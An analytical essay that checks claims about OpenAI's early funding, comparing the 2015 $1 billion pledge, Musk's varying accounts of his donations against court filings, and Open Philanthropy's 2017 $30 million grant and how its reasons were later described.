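OpenAI (2015) named nine funders in its launch announcement of 11 December 2015. Six were people: Musk, Altman, Brockman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, and Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator. The others were Amazon Web Services, the technology company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's research nonprofit. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion", OpenAI wrote, adding that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. It did not say how much each had promised.

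OpenAI has evidently edited that web page since, at least to update its Twitter handle. The Future of Life Institute (2015) reposted the announcement with the old handle, and the sentence about the $1 billion is the same there.

Journalists soon reported the promised money as already paid. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2015) wrote of "the $1 billion donated". Two days later, the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) described the money as spent, and the article attributed it to just five people.

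Musk described his part in the pledge in an email he wrote shortly before the launch. OpenAI (2024) published the email during his first lawsuit. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. He added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

The nine funders publicly pledged $1 billion together, and Musk privately offered to guarantee it. His share could have been small or almost the whole billion, depending on what the others gave. He chose the figure partly for how it would sound, so the announcement is weak evidence that it was the sum of nine firm promises.

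OpenAI's description of the pledge has changed. In March 2024 it wrote that Musk "said we should announce" the commitment. In counterclaims filed against him a year later, OpenAI (2025) relied on the same email to say that he had "pledged $1 billion in donations" and never honoured the pledge. The later wording has some basis, since a guarantee of the whole sum is a kind of pledge, but the filing's account of the launch doesn't name the eight other funders.

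At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed Musk on whether he had backed away from his commitment. Musk called some of the questions unfair and misleading, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). But he conceded, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes," and the words "up to" are consistent with the 2015 email. The quotation comes from TechYes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), which appears to copy The Verge's courtroom log.

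Musk wasn't the only one who fell short. By OpenAI's count in 2024, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total, roughly $135 million, was less than a seventh of the $1 billion, and some of it came from donors who were not among the nine, including Open Philanthropy. But the announcement set no deadline, and after 2019 OpenAI could raise money from investors instead.

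On the scale used for OpenAI's name, Musk's offer to cover the shortfall rates as documented, and the claim that OpenAI launched with a $1 billion pledge from Musk alone rates as contradicted.

### What Musk said he gave

Musk gave his highest figure on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote on Twitter that he was confused about how a nonprofit "to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion (Fortune, 2023). Two months later he told CNBC that the amount was around $50 million and that he wasn't sure of the exact number. Business 2 Community accused him of contradicting himself.

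Musk's lawyers used a lower figure. His first complaint put his contributions at more than $44 million, and the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) repeated that total. Fortune (2024) gave it as $44.6 million. In January 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers put the total at about $38 million in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The figure appears in a summary of facts that neither side disputed unless she noted otherwise.

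Press accounts differ on what Musk said in his September 2025 deposition about how much he gave OpenAI in total. Particle News reports that he acknowledged giving about $44.8 million, not $100 million. The court has released the transcript, which is the only safe source for the figure. It would also show whether Musk recalled the number himself or agreed to one that a lawyer read to him.

| Date | Source of the figure | Total | What it covers |
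|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk on Twitter | About $100 million | What he "donated" |
| May 2023 | Musk on CNBC | About $50 million | Money, though he was unsure of the amount |
| February 2024 | Musk's first complaint | More than $44 million | Contributions up to September 2020, with rent "in addition" |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Less than $45 million | What the nonprofit raised from him |
| May 2025 | *Second Amended Complaint* | More than $44 million | "Cash alone" |
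| September 2025 | Deposition, according to Particle News | About $44.8 million | Donations |
| January 2026 | Gonzalez Rogers's order | About $38 million | Quarterly gifts and rent |
| April 2026 | Musk in court | $38 million | His contribution "in monetary terms" |

OpenAI's March 2024 figure of "less than $45 million" isn't independent support for the $44 million. OpenAI published it five days after Musk filed his complaint and may have rounded up his number. The figure would also be true if he had given $38 million.

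### Cash, rent and cars

Gonzalez Rogers's total of $38 million includes $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent from September 2016 to September 2020, and $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017". Musk can't have paid that much in every quarter of those two years, because eight payments would come to $40 million. Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, a legal analytics company's estimate of what the case was worth, counts five quarterly payments and adds four Tesla cars for key employees. Five payments plus the rent make $37.7 million. The other $0.3 million could be the cars or rounding.

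The $44 million in Musk's complaints probably already includes the office rent, although his lawyers described the rent as something he paid on top of it. His first complaint lists over $15 million for 2016, nearly $20 million for 2017, about $3.5 million for 2018 and $3.48 million for 2019, which leaves about $2 million for 2020. The amounts for 2018 to 2020 look very much like the rent, because they add up to about $9 million and the judge wrote that Musk gave just under $10 million to pay for the office after he left the board. The phrase "in cash alone" is therefore probably wrong.

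If so, the remaining disagreement is about 2016 and 2017, for which the complaint implies about $35 million and the judge's figures about $28 million. The route the money took could explain part of the gap. Musk first gave through YC.org, a Y Combinator charity that passed donations on while OpenAI waited for its own tax-exempt status. He later used *donor-advised funds*, charity accounts whose donors give up ownership of their money but can recommend where it goes. A donor could count a gift when it enters such a fund, while the recipient would count it only when it arrives. Musk withheld a quarterly donation in August 2017, so $5 million might have entered a fund and never reached OpenAI. This is only a guess, but Musk's bank and fund statements would show whether it is right.

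The same arrangement could mislead anyone who relied on OpenAI's tax filings. Money that Musk gave through YC.org or a fund might not be listed under his name, so they could wrongly conclude that he had given very little.

In court, Musk said that after the others reassured him about the nonprofit in 2017, he "continued to donate over $10 million". According to TechYes' *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, he described giving $5 million a quarter and paying $3 million a year in rent, possibly through 2020. Four years of rent at that rate would be $12 million, close to the documented $12.7 million. But his quarterly gifts had stopped by the time he was reassured, so almost all of the $10 million must have been rent. A listener could easily have thought the quarterly gifts had continued.

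Musk's share of the donations also depends on the period counted. In a January 2026 filing, his lawyers said his $38 million made up 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding, Business Recorder reported. That implies early funding of about $63 million, less than half of what the nonprofit eventually raised. He may well have given 60% in the first years, but his share of all donations was under a third.

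News reports also describe the money differently. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press story saying that Musk had "invested" about $38 million. His lawyers likewise compared him to an early investor when they argued that he deserved a share of OpenAI's gains. But according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, Musk told the jury he had provided "essentially free funding", which describes a gift.

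### Where could $100 million have come from?

Musk's contributions of cash, rent and cars total less than half of the $100 million he claimed in a 2023 post. In court he said he had also contributed his reputation and that such things "all have value", before the judge told him to answer the question.

He may have been counting his reputation in 2023 too, but he wrote that he had "donated" the sum, which most readers would take to mean money. Two months later he gave CNBC a lower figure and said he wasn't sure of the exact number, so he was probably trying to recall an amount of money both times.

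Musk may also have remembered the $100 million figure but forgotten what it referred to, an error called source confusion. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise that amount, and Musk discussed it in his email about the pledge. Or he may have rounded up heavily in a post meant to make a point. Nothing from the time shows which happened.

The evidence contradicts the claim that Musk gave $100 million in money. The error favoured him, but he publicly stated a much lower figure nine months before he sued anyone, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive. During the lawsuits he had a financial reason to claim more, since he wanted the court to measure OpenAI's gains partly by his contributions. He lowered his figure anyway, presumably because both sides could check the payments.

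### Open Philanthropy's reasons in 2017

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be spread over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Nobody disputes the amount, which is almost four-fifths of Musk's total. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, describes the grant in almost the same words, so its notice isn't independent corroboration.

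Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations that were both advancing AI research and trying to build *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It thought being close to OpenAI would help it make safety research more respectable, get to know leading researchers and learn how the field worked. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for work on alignment and future policy problems.

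It also explained why the grant was so much larger than its others in this area. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. It said it was generally willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI as widely as possible, because it thought laboratories might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, but it thought some might arise later. It also didn't like to provide too much of any organisation's budget, but was comfortable doing so with OpenAI, which had other funding.

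At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier on the page, Open Philanthropy said it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits largely because of its technical advisers' views. It did not say whether it had consulted Amodei and Christiano on that choice.

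Dario and Daniela Amodei later helped found Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Knowing this makes the disclosure more striking today than it could have been in 2017, so anyone who remembers being alarmed by it then may be influenced by hindsight bias.

### How people explained the grant later

Karnofsky discussed the grant on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023. He thought it dated from 2016, a few months too early, though he may have been remembering when the discussions began. He said part of the purpose was to get a board seat for a few years, so that Open Philanthropy could help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development". He acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had harmed the world by speeding up AI and adding to the hype. He agreed that faster progress, other things being equal, was bad because it left less time to prepare.

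In a later online discussion, someone who seemed to know the people involved defended the grant. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also said that Altman had not been trying to sell a board seat and was happy for Open Philanthropy to join, and thought critics were wrong to assume that the grant had helped create OpenAI.

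| Later claim | Who makes it | In the 2017 account |
|---|---|---|
| The board seat would let Open Philanthropy help with governance. | Karnofsky | Present |
| OpenAI was at a crucial early stage. | Karnofsky | Absent |
| Karnofsky would press OpenAI's leaders to work on safety. | The online defender | Present |
| Altman welcomed Open Philanthropy without trying to sell a seat. | The online defender | Absent |
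| The grant was a mistake because OpenAI sped up AI. | Critics | Absent |
| The grant helped bring OpenAI into existence. | Critics, according to the defender | Contradicted |

OpenAI was 15 months old by then and had other donors, which contradicts the last claim. The claim about Altman is harder to judge. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had first approached it about money for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy had proposed this grant in response. Altman could still have been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined.

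Even a reason that was present in 2017 can become more important when it is retold. Open Philanthropy listed half a dozen benefits of the grant, including what it would learn and whom it would meet. In the podcast passage about the grant, Karnofsky mentioned only governance. He was giving a short answer and may have picked the most important reason, but someone who heard only the podcast would get a narrower idea of why Open Philanthropy made the grant.

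The most important omission from Open Philanthropy's list of reservations is the danger of accelerating AI. It even counted advancing the state of the art as a point in OpenAI's favour. This does not show that nobody at Open Philanthropy had considered the danger in 2017.

Open Philanthropy's published explanation of the grant left out some of its reasoning. It wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on the size of the grant, and Karnofsky said on the podcast that they had written about only "some of the thinking". The person who investigated the grant reviewed the text but didn't write it, and OpenAI's staff read it before publication. Open Philanthropy also had good reason not to publish a warning that OpenAI might do harm, because its director was about to join OpenAI's board.

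### Did the critics object at the time?

People who now call the grant a mistake may remember opposing it from the start. At least one critic did object in writing. The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (April 2017) estimated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He is not Reid Hoffman, who helped fund OpenAI.

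Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's public approval, and that each organisation was lending the other respectability. This differs from the later complaint that the grant helped speed up AI. His post is good evidence that the grant had critics in 2017, but it doesn't support later memories that the criticism was about a race.

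One commenter at the time said some people distrusted Karnofsky's judgement about AI and wanted somebody better on the board, while others were relieved that he had not handed over the money without conditions. Critics who can't point to anything from 2017 may still have objected, perhaps in private, so the lack of a record is weak evidence against them, just as it is against Karnofsky.

Next to the $1 billion pledge, the $30 million grant probably looked small, and anyone who believed the announcement could reasonably think that OpenAI didn't need it. But if OpenAI received the full $30 million, that was more than a fifth of everything the nonprofit had raised by 2024. OpenAI may have wanted the money more than Hoffman supposed.

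Corrections of this kind are possible because the amounts can be checked against financial records, although the parties did not agree on $38 million until 2026. Those records can't be used to correct Karnofsky's account of his reasons, or a critic's account of theirs. Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly after three years. If it kept notes, they could show when its staff first wrote down a concern about speeding up AI, but they couldn't rule out that someone had the concern earlier.
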